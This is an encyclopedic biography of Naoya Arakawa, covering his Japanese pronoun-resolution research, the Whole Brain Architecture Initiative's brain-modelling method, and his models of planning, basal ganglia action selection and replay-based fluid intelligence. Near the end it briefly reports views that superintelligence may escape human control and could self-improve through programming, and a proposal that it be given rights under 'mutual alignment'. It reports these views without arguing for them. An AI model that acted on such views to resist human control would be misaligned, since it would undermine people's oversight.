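# Naoya Arakawa: career and research on brain-inspired AI

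## Education, language processing and the turn to AGI, to 2015

Naoya Arakawa is a Japanese researcher who builds small, brain-based computer models of human cognition. Arakawa is a fellow and director of the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI), a Japanese non-profit founded in 2015 to promote human-like artificial general intelligence. Most of Arakawa's earlier career was in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.

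Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle a wide range of problems, including ones its designers did not foresee. Arakawa, Yamakawa and Ichise (2014), in *Actuality in the field of artificial general intelligence*, call a system "general" if its makers design it to learn many skills rather than do one set task. Wang and Goertzel, in *Introduction*, also require an ability to generalize to fundamentally new areas. A program that only plays chess meets neither standard.

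A cognitive architecture is a design that specifies the parts of a mind or agent, what each does and how they connect. An architecture for a household robot might have a memory for where the cups are, a planner that works out how to lay the table, and a component that picks the next movement. The design is biologically plausible if its mechanisms could exist in a real brain, given what neuroscientists know. A planner that stores a million situations exactly and searches them in order may help the robot lay the table very well, but no known brain circuit works that way.

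Researchers differ over how closely to follow the brain. *Requirements and Choices in Approaches for AGI* (2014), a post on a blog that Arakawa's 2015 slides cite, treats whole brain emulation, which copies an entire brain in software, as the extreme case of close imitation. Leabra, which imitates the brain organ by organ, and Spaun, which simulates neurons that signal in brief spikes, are more abstract. DeSTIN is only loosely inspired by the neocortex (the brain's folded outer sheet) and the basal ganglia (deeper structures that help to select actions).

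In the speaker's biography for a 2025 conference talk, *Computational Implementation of Frontal Lobe Functions*, Arakawa lists a bachelor's degree in biophysical engineering from Osaka University, a master's in systems science from Tokyo Institute of Technology and a PhD in philosophy from Temple University. The biography does not give dates for the degrees. Arakawa (2019) adds in *Socially Beneficial Agents with Biologically Inspired Artificial Intelligence* that the doctorate was in philosophy of language.

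### Language processing at ATR and JustSystem

According to the 2025 biography, Arakawa's employers during the language-processing years included ATR, a Japanese telecommunications research institute, and JustSystem, a Japanese software company. Arakawa's reports for ATR's speech-translation laboratory describe the work most clearly.

In *Evaluation of Centering Theory with regard to Pronoun Antecedent Determination* (1995), an internal report, Arakawa tested centering theory, which holds that one element stands out at any point in a conversation and that a pronoun tends to refer to it. The usual ranking of prominence puts the topic first (in Japanese, the phrase marked by the particle *wa*), then the subject, then the object. The theory also holds that a noun keeps its prominence once a pronoun has referred to it.

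Arakawa wrote a program that looked back from each pronoun over the earlier nouns. It discarded any noun whose features clashed with the pronoun's, so that "she" could not refer to a man called Taro, and any noun that depended on the same verb as the pronoun. It then scored what remained, in essence by this formula:

score = 0.98^d × (role weight + focus bonus)

Here *d* is the distance from noun to pronoun in morphemes, which are words or meaningful parts of words. The role weight depends on whether the noun is, for example, a topic or a subject, and the focus bonus goes to nouns that the program has already matched with a pronoun. The program picks the noun with the highest score. Suppose an ordinary noun lies 10 morphemes back, a topic lies 30 back, and neither gets the bonus. With every weight at 1.0, the scores are 0.82 and 0.55, so the program picks the ordinary noun. In one of Arakawa's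 settings, the topic's weight rose to 1.40 and the other weights fell to 0.90. The scores then become 0.74 and 0.76, so the program picks the topic.

If centering theory were right about Japanese, settings of that kind should have improved the results, but they made them worse. Arakawa ran the program on 226 travel dialogues, most of them telephone calls, in which 272 pronouns or similar expressions referred back to a noun. The program got 151 right with equal weights, 140 with the topic at 1.40, and 130 with the steepest version of the full ranking. The best setting got 153 right, or 56%, two more than with no ranking. Preferring the nearest suitable noun was generally the best policy.

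The test of lasting prominence was weaker, and Arakawa called it preliminary. One bonus raised the score slightly, but there were too few cases to rule out chance. The program also ignored zero pronouns, which Japanese speakers leave out. Its task was easier than a working translator's, because its input was a grammatical analysis that people had corrected by hand. Some of the difficulty was specific to telephone calls. A clerk opens with "This is N", and much later the caller says *sochira* ("your end") to mean N. In one dialogue the two were 47 sentences apart.

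Feature matching appears again in the title of a 1997 paper, *Semantic and Discourse Processing with a Feature Structure-based Production System*. A feature structure is a list of attributes with their values. "The guest wants a room" might become "act = want, agent = guest, object = room". A production system is a program of if-then rules, each of which fires when its "if" part matches something in memory. In an invented example, a rule could make the program ask for the date if a guest wants a room and the date slot is empty. The answer fills the slot, which may set off another rule. Chains of such rules, which someone has to write, let a program follow a conversation as well as parse single sentences.

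Arakawa (1998) took up zero pronouns in *The Recognition of Noun Usage and Pronominal Anaphora in Japanese*, after naming them as the natural next step in the 1995 report. Anaphora is the use of an expression to refer back to something already mentioned. A Japanese speaker can say the equivalent of "Taro bought a book. Hasn't read yet", with no word for "he" or "it" in the second sentence. English needs both words, so a translation program has to recover them. *Pronoun Resolution in Japanese Sentences Using Surface Expressions and Examples* makes the same point about translation, and reports 78% precision on test sentences for a method that covered zero pronouns. That figure is not directly comparable with Arakawa's 56% because the two come from different material. Arakawa also wanted only enough correct answers to test a theory.

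The other half of the 1998 report concerns nouns. Arakawa sorted their uses into classes that include the demonstrative (pointing at something, as in "this key"), the indexical (dependent on who is speaking, where and when, as with "today") and the anaphoric (referring back to something already mentioned). In English, articles help a program recognize anaphoric uses, since "an old man" usually introduces someone new and "the old man" usually refers to someone already known. Japanese has no articles, so *ojiisan* ("old man") can appear unchanged in two successive sentences. *An Estimate of Referent of Noun Phrases in Japanese Sentences* explains that this makes it hard to tell whether a noun refers back at all. According to Arakawa's web page for the report, it stayed internal until February 2000.

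*Semantic Analysis based on Ontologies with Semantic Web Standards* (2008) appeared ten years after the 1998 report. In computing, an ontology is a structured vocabulary of concepts, which might record that an inn is a kind of lodging and that lodging is a kind of place. The Semantic Web was a plan to publish such knowledge online in a form that programs can read, and by 2008 its basic standards, RDF(S) and OWL, were in place. In *An Analysis of Semantic Web Applications based on Ontological Engineering*, Kozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2008) found that some systems built on these technologies were already in practical use. Semantic analysis with an ontology turns a sentence into statements that use the ontology's concepts. "The guest booked an inn" might become a booking whose agent is a guest and whose object is an inn. A program can then answer yes to "Did anyone book lodging?", even though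 the original sentence doesn't contain the word "lodging".

### The binding problem

Arakawa's papers shifted to AGI in 2013. The field had a small research community by then. Its members were at odds with mainstream AI and had held separate conferences since 2008 and launched a journal in 2009, according to *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field. Arakawa presented *Information Binding with Dynamic Associative Representations* at a workshop of the sixth conference.

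Two coloured shapes illustrate the problem in the title. If a neural network has four units that respond to red, blue, squares and circles respectively, a red square and a blue circle shown together will switch on all four, as will a blue square and a red circle. Both scenes leave the network in the same state, so nothing in it records which colour belongs to which shape.

Conventional programs do not have this difficulty. They keep a record for the square and write "red" in its colour field, which is the basic operation of assigning a value to a variable. *Variable Binding*, a set of notes on the problem, remarks that researchers who work with symbols therefore do not notice it. The problem is serious for language because "The guest called the clerk" and "The clerk called the guest" contain the same words, and a network that only registers which words are present cannot distinguish who called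 whom.

The standard answer, which the notes trace to Christoph von der Malsburg's work of 1981, is that units for features of the same object fire at the same time. The units for "red" and "square" fire together at one moment, and those for "blue" and "circle" at another. A rival answer gives the network units for combinations, such as one for red squares. Critics object that this takes too many units. Ten colours and ten shapes need 100 units instead of 20, and adding ten sizes raises the number to 1,000. Critics also say the units are too specific, so that what a network learns about red squares does not carry over to red circles. O'Reilly and Busby, in *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations*, defended combination units against both objections with a model in which each unit responds loosely to a range of combinations.

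Arakawa proposed the "dynamic associative representations" named in the title. In an associative representation, one pattern of activity calls up another, as the smell of smoke calls up the thought of fire. "Dynamic" seems to mean that these associations can change with the scene. A link between red and square has to hold while a red square is in view, then give way to another, since the next square may be blue.

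### The 2014 overview and the change of field

A year later, Arakawa cited the binding paper in an overview written with Hiroshi Yamakawa of Fujitsu Laboratories and Ryutaro Ichise of Japan's National Institute of Informatics. The overview gives Arakawa's affiliation as "freelance". The citation appears in a passage on language, where Arakawa and colleagues argue that both main traditions in AI have difficulties. Symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and definitions, handles everyday categories poorly because people often judge membership by likeness to a typical example rather than by definition. That objection seems to apply to ontologies like those in Arakawa's 2008 paper. Networks that learn from data had the opposite weakness before large language models, struggling with the generative side of language, in which a finite set of rules yields endless new sentences. To handle this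 well, a system must be able to bind words to roles.

Language is one of four hard problems in the overview. Another is the frame problem, the risk that a machine takes impractically long to find the facts relevant to a decision. The authors suggest that a system based on association might avoid this problem, since it would retrieve the most relevant facts first. They also discuss symbol grounding, or how symbols get their meaning from contact with the world, and imagination, the ability to represent the past, the future and other people's minds.

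The authors write that science did not understand the brain well enough for anyone to build a thinking machine simply by imitating it, but that the brain could offer strong hints. They are more skeptical of forecasts, because experts had for decades predicted AGI a few decades ahead, and would rather see someone list the cognitive functions and the methods for achieving each, then look for the gaps. They also reject the Turing test as a measure of generality, because it rewards a program for passing as human in typed conversation and ignores everything a body can do.

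*Requirements and Choices in Approaches for AGI*, from October of the same year, contains a list much like the one called for in the overview. According to the post, an AGI needs an architecture that can plan and carry out plans, concepts that emerge through learning, associative memory based on statistics, and language. If mental development matters, the AGI also needs a body and the ability to acquire language. The post mentions information binding only in a note, among other necessary functions that it does not discuss.

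Arakawa had also begun to report on the field to Japanese readers. An account of the 2013 AGI conference by Arakawa and Rafal Rzepka appeared in the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's *Artificial Intelligence Vol. 29 No. 3* (2014), in a special issue edited by Yamakawa and Ichise. Arakawa's 2015 slides, *Human-Level AI & Phenomenology*, related AI to the philosophical study of experience as it appears to the person who has it.

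It is clearer when Arakawa changed fields than why. The 2025 biography mentions both the career in language processing and the current work on biologically plausible models, but gives no reason for the move. In the 2019 talk Arakawa argues for imitating the brain, but that does not explain the departure from language processing. The order of the publications suggests that Arakawa moved from language to the question of how a network could represent a sentence, and from there to general intelligence. This is an inference, though the overview's use of the binding paper is consistent with it. The change was not complete either, since the publication index *Naoya Arakawa* lists a 2015 paper on a software platform for brain-inspired computing and a 2016 paper on an ontology-based map converter for intelligent vehicles.

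## Work at the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative and the case for human-like AI, from 2015

WBAI opened in August 2015, two years after Arakawa's papers shifted to AGI. In *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative* (2016), Arakawa and Hiroshi Yamakawa write that WBAI runs seminars and hackathons (short events where engineers build software together), compiles teaching materials, develops software platforms and helps research communities communicate. Yamakawa, who also worked on the 2014 overview, is WBAI's chairperson, according to his profile on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

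Arakawa's posts at WBAI are hard to date. Arakawa had joined by 2016, perhaps at the founding, since a paper from that year lists WBAI as Arakawa's affiliation. In a talk in October 2019, Arakawa called it "where I currently work". Arakawa uses the title "Fellow/Director" in the 2025 biography but gives no year of appointment.

In the 2019 talk, Arakawa gave a more modest account of WBAI's research than the 2016 paper did. He said that WBAI basically does not do research and development itself, but promotes and supports it. It had a partnership with Project AGI, a research group based in Australia, and was helping to promote the Animal-AI Olympics. People at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence organized that contest, in which software agents in a virtual environment faced tests inspired by animal cognition. The prizes totalled $32,000, and a $4,000 "WBA Prize" was offered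 for the most biologically plausible entry. Judging biological plausibility requires an agreed measure of it, which WBAI's researchers were still working out a year later.

### From brain circuits to software

The whole brain architecture approach is a plan to build human-like AGI by modelling the parts of the brain and connecting them as the brain does. Yamakawa (2021), in *The whole brain architecture approach*, justifies it by the large number of possible designs. If a mind needed 20 parts and engineers had five candidate mechanisms for each, there would be about 95 trillion combinations, even before considering how to connect the parts. The brain is one combination that works, so Yamakawa proposes to look for designs similar to it.

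Few people know both neuroscience and software engineering well enough to do this alone, so Yamakawa splits the work. People who know neuroscience write a specification, called the brain reference architecture, and programmers build from it.

The specification starts with the brain's wiring, which the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI) records in a format called brain information flow. This is a network diagram in which each node is a circuit and each link is a bundle of axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons. The smallest circuit is a group of neurons of one type in one region. WBAI's *Brain-morphic Software Design Guide* (2023) uses the working assumption that all neurons in such a group encode the same kind of information, so a programmer can represent their output as one variable. Yamakawa chose this level of detail as a compromise. A single block for the whole hippocampus,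 a region important for memory, would be too coarse to reproduce behaviour, while modelling the chemistry inside each neuron would make the software too complicated and require too much computing power.

Yamakawa describes the combined data as "chimeric" because the sources for the neocortex are mainly human, while those for other regions often come from rodents and nonhuman primates. This weakens any claim that software based on these data copies the human brain in particular.

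Assigning functions to the circuits is harder, because neuroscientists have worked out the operating principles of only a few regions. Designers begin with a region and a guess at its overall function. They list as many ways as they can to break that function into smaller ones, matching each smaller function to a circuit and each exchange of data to a connection. They then reject any version that contradicts findings from neuroscience, psychology, evolution or development. WBAI calls each version a hypothetical component diagram. The wiring and the diagrams together make up the brain reference architecture.

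Yamakawa illustrates this with the basal ganglia, whose overall function in the example is to learn from reward. One circuit, in the striatum, estimates how good each available action is. Another sends out dopamine to signal how far the outcome differed from what the animal expected. In the standard theory, that signal is:

error = reward + discounted value of the new situation − value expected

If a rat expects a reward of 0.4 from pressing a lever but gets 1, and can expect no further reward, the error is 0.6 and the rat's estimate for pressing the lever rises. Designers could reject a rival diagram on anatomy alone if it sent this error signal along a route where no axons run.

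A circuit's anatomy is often consistent with several functions, though. WBAI's guide describes two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, so that the more strongly driven group silences the other. Such a circuit could choose between two actions. To extend the example, it could also select one of two ways to see an ambiguous drawing. WBAI concedes in the guide that there is little guarantee a diagram is true of the brain, and it allows contradictory diagrams for the same circuit.

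Programmers then build a module for each component. They start with simple rule-based stand-ins, so the whole system runs early on, and gradually replace these with modules that learn. Yamakawa recommends this because learning modules often don't behave as designed, and a system with several of them quickly becomes hard to control.

BriCA (Brain-inspired Computing Architecture) is a platform for connecting the modules. Arakawa explains in *Solving a Delayed Match-to-Sample Task with Sequential Memory* (2023) that it passes information between them along defined connections at each time step. In a chain from vision to memory to action, an image would need one step to reach memory and another to affect the action. The paper reports on one of several small models that Arakawa built with BriCA. The approach does not depend on BriCA, since Yamakawa also lists general machine-learning tools such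 as PyTorch as candidates.

The shared specification is meant to help teams combine separate projects. Suppose one team builds a program that solves mazes and another builds one that recognizes places, and both contain a module for the same part of the hippocampus. The labels help the teams notice the overlap and compare the two modules. The teams can then keep the more brain-like one or design a new one that combines the strengths of both.

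Yamakawa also wants developers to keep checking how closely the software resembles the brain, because the resemblance tends to weaken as a project progresses. Developers can compare the software's wiring with the specification, each module's behaviour with its design, and the timing of its activity with that of real neurons. They can also test how well the whole system performs, or disable part of the software and see whether the resulting faults resemble those of a brain injury.

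### Arakawa's part in the work

Arakawa's clearest contribution is to the description of circuits. Arakawa was first author, with Yamakawa, of a 2020 conference paper on the brain information flow format, and Yamakawa cites that paper as the source for the format. In 2021 acknowledgements, Yamakawa thanks separate groups for developing the method, collecting anatomical data, writing related software and improving the technique for assigning functions. Arakawa is listed first of eleven people in the method group and does not appear in the others.

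Arakawa's publications suggest a wider role than that. He wrote the 2015 paper on BriCA with six others, including Koichi Takahashi, the first author. Yamakawa, Arakawa and Takahashi wrote a 2017 workshop paper, *Reinterpreting the Cortical Circuit*, and a 2020 paper on using the reference architecture to evaluate biological plausibility. Also in 2020, Yoshimasa Tawatsuji, Arakawa and Yamakawa used the circuit format to describe the pathways behind saccades, the quick jumps of the eyes from one point to another. By 2023 Arakawa was also contributing to the technique for assigning functions. The University of Tokyo's *Publications* page lists a paper on a revised version of the technique, written by Yamakawa, Arakawa, Tawatsuji, Yuta Ashihara and two others.

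Tawatsuji, Ashihara, Arakawa and Yamakawa also presented the Brain Reference Architecture Editorial System (BRAES) in 2023. The website, which opened in February that year, works rather like a scientific journal for circuit data. Contributors submit a spreadsheet and diagrams, software checks the format, and accepted entries appear under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit.

How far all this has come is easiest to judge against Yamakawa's 2021 roadmap, which has four milestones:

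1. a wiring description of almost the whole brain
2. component diagrams for almost the whole brain
3. integrated software that covers almost the whole brain
4. a search for AGI designs by running and testing that software in a virtual environment

Arakawa, Takahashi, Tawatsuji and Ashihara were among Yamakawa's co-authors on a later roadmap, *Technology roadmap toward the completion of whole-brain architecture with BRA-driven development* (2023). The April 2024 revision of WBAI's guide refers to a wiring dataset for the entire brain, which seems to correspond to the first milestone.

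The third was still some way off in 2025. In *A Study on the Brain-Morphic Software Implementation and Testing System (BITS)*, Yamakawa, Tawatsuji, Arakawa and Ashihara (2025) write that the approach "struggles with building large-scale brain-inspired systems". Arakawa was the only one of the four whose sole affiliation was WBAI. They propose a framework that guides developers from design to testing. For each circuit, a developer can choose a detailed model whose neurons signal in spikes, which is closer to biology, or an abstract neural network, which needs less computation. Ten years after WBAI's founding, its researchers had a detailed method and a growing specification, but apparently no working model of the whole brain.

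### The 2019 argument for resembling the brain

Arakawa made the fullest public case for this work on 4 October 2019, at a conference called AI to Bridge the Borders. Arakawa argued that the AI of the time was good at recognizing patterns, but that people would also want machines that can handle objects, communicate and work alongside them. Such machines would need general intelligence. Humans already have it and communicate easily with each other, so it is natural to consider copying the human brain.

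The argument depends on the claim that a system becomes more human-like the more closely it resembles the human brain. This is plausible for a perfect copy with a human body and upbringing, but less clear for partial copies, which are all that anyone can build. An accurate model of the whole brain except the hippocampus would resemble a brain very closely, but it might behave like a person with severe amnesia. Arakawa also recognized that the brain may be too complex to mimic, and that many researchers may prefer just to take inspiration from it.

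Arakawa next suggested that people and human-like machines would find it easier to understand each other and to communicate, though the slide has a question mark after both points. Arakawa's reason was that a similar "constitution" provides a common background. In Arakawa's 1995 dialogues, for example, a caller who said *sochira* relied on the clerk to remember a name from much earlier in the call. A machine that remembered and forgot roughly as people do might be better at guessing what a caller assumes it still remembers.

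But people are built alike and still misunderstand and deceive each other. Large language models are a bigger problem for the argument, because they converse fluently without being built like a brain. Arakawa's *A Language Model Grounded to a Simple Visual Environment with Active Vision* (2025) describes training such a model on paired images and text as apparently sound engineering but biologically implausible. Resemblance to the brain therefore isn't necessary for easy communication. It might still help people predict what a machine will do or notice when it has misunderstood, but that is a narrower claim than the one in the talk.

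Researchers could test that narrower claim by giving people two equally skilled agents, only one of them modelled on the brain, and measuring how well people predict each agent's mistakes. Arakawa's slides cite no such experiment, only several conferences and a 2017 review by DeepMind researchers. These show that others were interested in brain-inspired AI, but not that it is easier to talk to. Arakawa's later models don't provide that evidence either, since Arakawa scored them on tasks such as matching patterns and describing moving shapes.

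Arakawa had another, more convincing reason for using the brain. The human brain has a single architecture, so neuroscientists and engineers who would not agree on an invented design can use it as common ground. The 2023 editorial system applies this idea. However, not every dispute can be settled by studying the brain, so WBAI has to accept contradictory diagrams.

### Bad humans, mental illness and black boxes

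In the same talk, Arakawa raised the objection that a faithful copy of a human would include human faults, noting that some humans are "really bad" and that humans can become mentally ill. Arakawa answered that simulation could help researchers understand bad behaviour, and human nature in general, and then control the badness in AI. Simulating mental disorders might also help researchers find cures.

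The argument has some merit, because researchers can pause a simulation, restart it from the same state and switch off one module at a time, none of which they can do with a violent person. If aggression disappeared whenever they disabled a particular connection, they would have a good lead on its cause. But the argument works only if the simulation is accurate enough to go wrong for the same reasons as a person. It also works only if understanding a fault is enough to correct it, and psychiatrists can describe many disorders that they cannot cure. Researchers would have to build the badly behaved system before they could study it, so they would need another way to contain it in the meantime. Arakawa ended this part of the argument with the word "hopefully" and again offered no experiment to support it.

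Yamakawa's 2021 paper contains a similar idea and adds the reverse, that knowledge of human cognitive impairment might help engineers deal with problem behaviour in brain-inspired AI. They could start from what clinicians already know. Yamakawa presents this as a possible application and reports no test of it.

Arakawa also said in 2019 that machine learning systems are generally "black boxes", and that simulated humans might help explain them. The whole brain architecture approach could do this only in part. Labeling a module "estimates the value of actions" in a diagram shows its purpose, but if the module is a neural network, its inner workings may still be obscure. Interpretability research, which studies such networks directly, has advanced since the talk, but researchers still have no complete account of how a large model works.

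The talk included a forecast, again with a question mark, of AGI or human-like AI in 10 or 20 years, which would mean between 2029 and 2039. Five years earlier, Arakawa and two co-authors had been skeptical of such predictions.

### The 2023 research map and views on risk

In January 2023 Arakawa published a diagram of AGI research with a commentary, *Memo: AGI Research Map 2023-01*. It treats human-like AI as one of several options, which it sorts by a series of choices. Researchers who do not aim at human cognitive functions may end up with something like AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent that learns to maximize reward in any computable environment. Arakawa warns that such systems may be inefficient at tasks that humans do efficiently.

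Researchers who do aim at human functions must decide whether to model humans as well. If they don't, they may build AGI that functions like a human but has a different structure. If they do, they can model human psychology or go further and mimic the brain. This is more careful than the argument in the 2019 talk, which left out the possibility that AGI could behave like a human without being structured like one.

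The choice affects which abilities a system needs. Arakawa lists language, social intelligence, causal thinking and a developed sense of quantity as specific to humans, and regards some of them as optional for other kinds of AGI. An agent that communicated with people in logical formulae, for example, might not need human social intelligence. But every AGI would need two broad kinds of problem solving: making predictions and decisions from statistics, as machine learning does, and searching for a solution that meets a set of conditions, such as a timetable in which no teacher has two classes at once.

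Arakawa places computer programming in the second group and calls it "a key element for self-improving superintelligence". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability, and a system that can write programs might be able to improve its own code. The memo does not discuss how fast this could happen or how anyone might control it. Arakawa also states that humans have all the listed problem-solving abilities and that any AGI needs them. If so, human-like AGI would also have this key element, and its likeness to humans would not by itself prevent self-improvement.

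Arakawa seems to have published little else on AI risk and nothing substantial on governance. The post *Research Plan (Review) as of 2026-01* gives the scientific aim of understanding human cognitive functions by building them in a biologically plausible way. It does not repeat the 2019 argument about social benefit.

WBAI and Yamakawa have gone further than Arakawa did in his talk, where he claimed only that communication might be easier. WBAI's stated vision, as Arakawa presented it in 2019, is a world in which AI exists in harmony with humanity. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Understanding AGI* (2017), Yamakawa suggested that the approach would make it easier to create AI with the same behaviour and values as humans. The worry about bad humans that Arakawa raised in his talk is a reason to doubt that human values would be enough.

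Yamakawa (2024), in *超知能と人類の架け橋としてのヒト脳型AI* ("Human-brain-like AI as a bridge between superintelligence and humanity"), warns that people may be unable to control superintelligence, which could threaten human survival. Yamakawa argues that people should recognize superintelligence as having rights and that the two sides should adjust to each other, which Yamakawa calls "mutual alignment". AGI modelled on the human brain could help build trust between them, because it would think like a person at close to the speed of a superintelligence. Yamakawa wrote this paper alone, though Arakawa has co-written many of Yamakawa's technical papers.

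## Models of planning, action selection and fluid intelligence, 2020 to 2025

Arakawa's models are much smaller than the whole-brain software that WBAI is working towards. Several of them concern fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, such as how to open a new kind of lock, without relying on learned skills. Psychologists contrast it with crystallized intelligence, which consists of learned skills such as reciting the seven times table.

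### Planning as a search for subgoals

*Planning with Brain-inspired AI* (Arakawa, 2020) surveys engineers' and neuroscientists' models of planning, a typical function of fluid intelligence. Arakawa defines planning as producing a sequence of actions that leads from the current situation to a goal and meets any constraints. The planner has to do this "in the mind" before acting. For example, a rat plans its route through a maze if it pictures the corridors before moving, rather than trying every corridor until it finds the food.

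A planner needs to represent the situation, the goal, the available actions and their likely results. It also has to evaluate those results, search among possible sequences and keep its attention on the task. Arakawa matched these components to parts of the brain, mostly in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the frontal lobes:

| Component | Main regions |
|---|---|
| Current situation | The visual pathways for "what" and "where", which lead to the prefrontal cortex |
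| Goal | Outer (lateral) prefrontal cortex |
| Available actions | Inner (medial) prefrontal cortex, perhaps with simulated results from the hippocampus |
| Evaluation | Orbital prefrontal cortex, above the eyes, for things perceived; medial prefrontal cortex for actions |
| Memory for what remains to be done | Upper outer (dorsolateral) prefrontal cortex |
| Attention | Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex for focusing; lower inner (ventromedial) prefrontal cortex for shutting out distractions |

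Search is harder to assign to a brain region. Arakawa cites evidence that the dorsolateral region represents a task's final goal, but expects search to involve all the other functions too. The survey also includes a role for conscious access, in which information in one specialized part of the brain becomes available to many others. For example, a driver thinking about the way home may ignore most of the street but notice a "road closed" sign, and can then change the plan.

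Arakawa proposed a simple procedure for the search. Suppose a child wants a biscuit tin on a high shelf. If the tin is in sight, a module representing the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex selects it as the goal. If it is out of sight, a module for the area around the hippocampus recalls past situations, and the dorsolateral module chooses a goal from those. The system then recalls possible subgoals, such as standing on a chair, and favours those that are probable in the circumstances, close to the goal and likely to bring reward. Next it checks whether it can recall a way to get from the floor to the chair and from the chair to the tin. It repeats this with other subgoals until it has an unbroken chain.

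Arakawa reported no implementation of this procedure in the survey and left readers to decide whether it was a good model of the brain. Psychologists often test planning with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, but a solver can follow a fixed recipe without searching. Arakawa preferred route-finding, provided that the agent's test maps differ from its training maps, because otherwise it may memorize the routes.

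In 2020 Arakawa judged that AI could not plan at a human level unless someone first put the problem into symbols, and concluded that it made practical sense to learn from the brain. By late 2026, language-model agents given instructions in ordinary language often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Software is an easier case than a kitchen because code is already symbolic, but engineers built these agents without a model of the prefrontal cortex.

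### Proposing an action and deciding whether to take it

Arakawa built a model of the loop between the neocortex and the basal ganglia, which helps turn plans into action. The basal ganglia receive signals from the neocortex and send signals back to its frontal areas through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, according to Computational Cognitive Neuroscience's *Basal ganglia*. Arakawa described the model in the blog post *A Minimal Cortex-Basal Ganglia Architecture* (2021) and later revised it. Because the loop serves most of the cortex, a working model could be reused in larger systems.

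Arakawa (2024), in *Implementation of a Model of the Cortex Basal Ganglia Loop*, starts from the hypothesis that the cortex proposes an action and the basal ganglia decide whether to carry it out. One argument for this division is that the basal ganglia may have too few output neurons to pick out one action among many, though they could still give a general signal to go ahead. The human neocortex has roughly 100 million minicolumns (small vertical groups of neurons), while the part of the basal ganglia that controls the thalamus has roughly 100,000 neurons, or about one for every thousand minicolumns. Arakawa concedes that minicolumns may not represent actions.

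The test task has four cues, each a string of three digits, and two possible actions. The first action is correct for the cues 110 and 001, and the second is correct for 011 and 100. No single digit determines the correct action, so the agent has to combine digits.

Suppose the cue is 110. The cortex module's proposals are guesses at first, and it might propose the second action, which is wrong. The basal ganglia module receives the cue and the proposal and outputs Go or NoGo. If it outputs Go, the agent takes the wrong action and receives a reward of −0.7. If it outputs NoGo, nothing happens. If the cortex module instead proposes the first action and the basal ganglia module outputs Go, a reward of 1 arrives one time step later. After enough trials, the basal ganglia module learns to block the wrong proposal and allow the right one. The penalty is essential because, without it, a wrong Go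 is no worse than NoGo, and the module learns to output Go every time.

The cortex module receives no reward signal and instead learns to predict the action the agent carries out. Because the basal ganglia increasingly let through only good actions, the cortex learns to propose them without guessing. The model thus reconciles two common views of the brain, that the cortex learns by prediction and that the basal ganglia learn from reward.

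The cortex has to rely more on its predictions as they improve. In 2021 Arakawa achieved this by setting the probability of using a prediction to the agent's success rate. The 2024 paper instead gives the probability as the mean squared error of the predictions. This wording is probably a mistake, because taken literally it would make the cortex use its predictions less as they improved, and it contradicts the paper's statement that the role of random noise declines.

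Arakawa tried several learning methods for the basal ganglia module. In the 2021 experiments, two standard methods brought the average reward for Go close to 1 after about 4,000 trials. A third, PPO, showed no apparent learning, and Arakawa could not identify why. A simple counting method learned faster. It estimated the chance of reward as (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2), where *k* is the number of rewards in *n* attempts. The 2024 version used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much reward each choice will bring.

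For comparison, Arakawa gave the whole task to a plain deep Q-network with no separate cortex or basal ganglia and plotted its average reward over five runs, but drew no conclusion about which system did better. The case for the model therefore rests on its likeness to the brain, which is partial. Arakawa left out the thalamus, treated the basal ganglia as a single block, and noted that deep Q-networks use engineering tricks that may have no counterpart in the brain. The reward also had to arrive after one step, because basic reinforcement learning failed with longer delays. A cortex that copies whatever the agent does may also settle on a mediocre habit, so Arakawa suggested adding occasional random proposals or letting reward influence the cortex too.

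### Finding a rule by replaying events

Tasks with longer delays need memory, which became central to Arakawa's work on fluid intelligence. In *A Model of Fluid Intelligence based on Replay* (2022), Arakawa described fluid intelligence as the ability to discover a policy, or rule for action, from one or a few examples. On this view, a neural network that solves a puzzle after training on thousands of similar ones is using crystallized intelligence.

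Arakawa described the proposed process in a blog version, *A Model of Fluid Intelligence based on Examining Experienced Sequences* (2022). An agent reviews a successful sequence of events, picks out features and relations that might matter, and forms a hypothesis. It then checks the hypothesis against other sequences and remembers the hypotheses it has rejected.

Arakawa illustrated the process with a delayed match-to-sample task, in which the subject sees a sample figure, waits, and then judges whether a new figure matches it. The agent might first guess that it should respond whenever a figure appears after a blank screen, since those events are close together in time. That rule sometimes fails, so the agent drops it. When it replays a success, it notices that the two figures had the same shape and tries that as the rule.

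The same process could in principle handle Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which the subject completes a grid of figures. The agent would form a hypothesis about how the figures change across the first row, check it on the second, and use it to fill the gap in the third. However, the proposal assumes that the agent can already recognize when two figures have the same shape or when one is a rotated copy of the other, which is a large part of solving the puzzle. The proposal also included no software implementation.

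Arakawa built a simpler version the next year, using short strings of binary digits instead of pictures. In an earlier attempt at the matching task, the agent had learned what to attend to and what to do as separate skills, and could not identify which whole sequences led to success. The agent in *Solving a Delayed Match-to-Sample Task with Sequential Memory* therefore stored complete episodes. Each episode began with a cue indicating which attribute to compare, followed by a sample, a blank and the target.

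The agent looked for past episodes that had begun like the current one and followed the highest-scoring one to its end. The score for each type of episode was its success rate multiplied by its number of successes. A type that had succeeded in its only attempt scored 1, and one that had succeeded in eight of ten attempts scored 6.4, so the agent preferred the well-tested option to a possible fluke.

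The simplest setting had 480 combinations of inputs and choices, and the agent usually solved the task within a few hundred trials. Three standard reinforcement learners did not appear to learn it properly. Arakawa had expected this because the task needs working memory, which simple reinforcement learning lacks. The comparison is evidence that memory matters, but it does not show that this kind of memory is the best. A reinforcement learner with its own memory would have been a stronger baseline.

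Arakawa acknowledged that the agent was not biologically plausible, because it stored episodes in an ordinary data structure and required exact matches. The next step was to build the memory from something closer to neurons.

### A neural memory for sequences

In *Implementation of Neural Sequence Memory* (2024), Arakawa explains why storing a sequence by simply linking each event to the next fails. In the sequence ABAACCDAB, A is followed by B, A or C at different points, so links learned from A alone don't specify which comes next.

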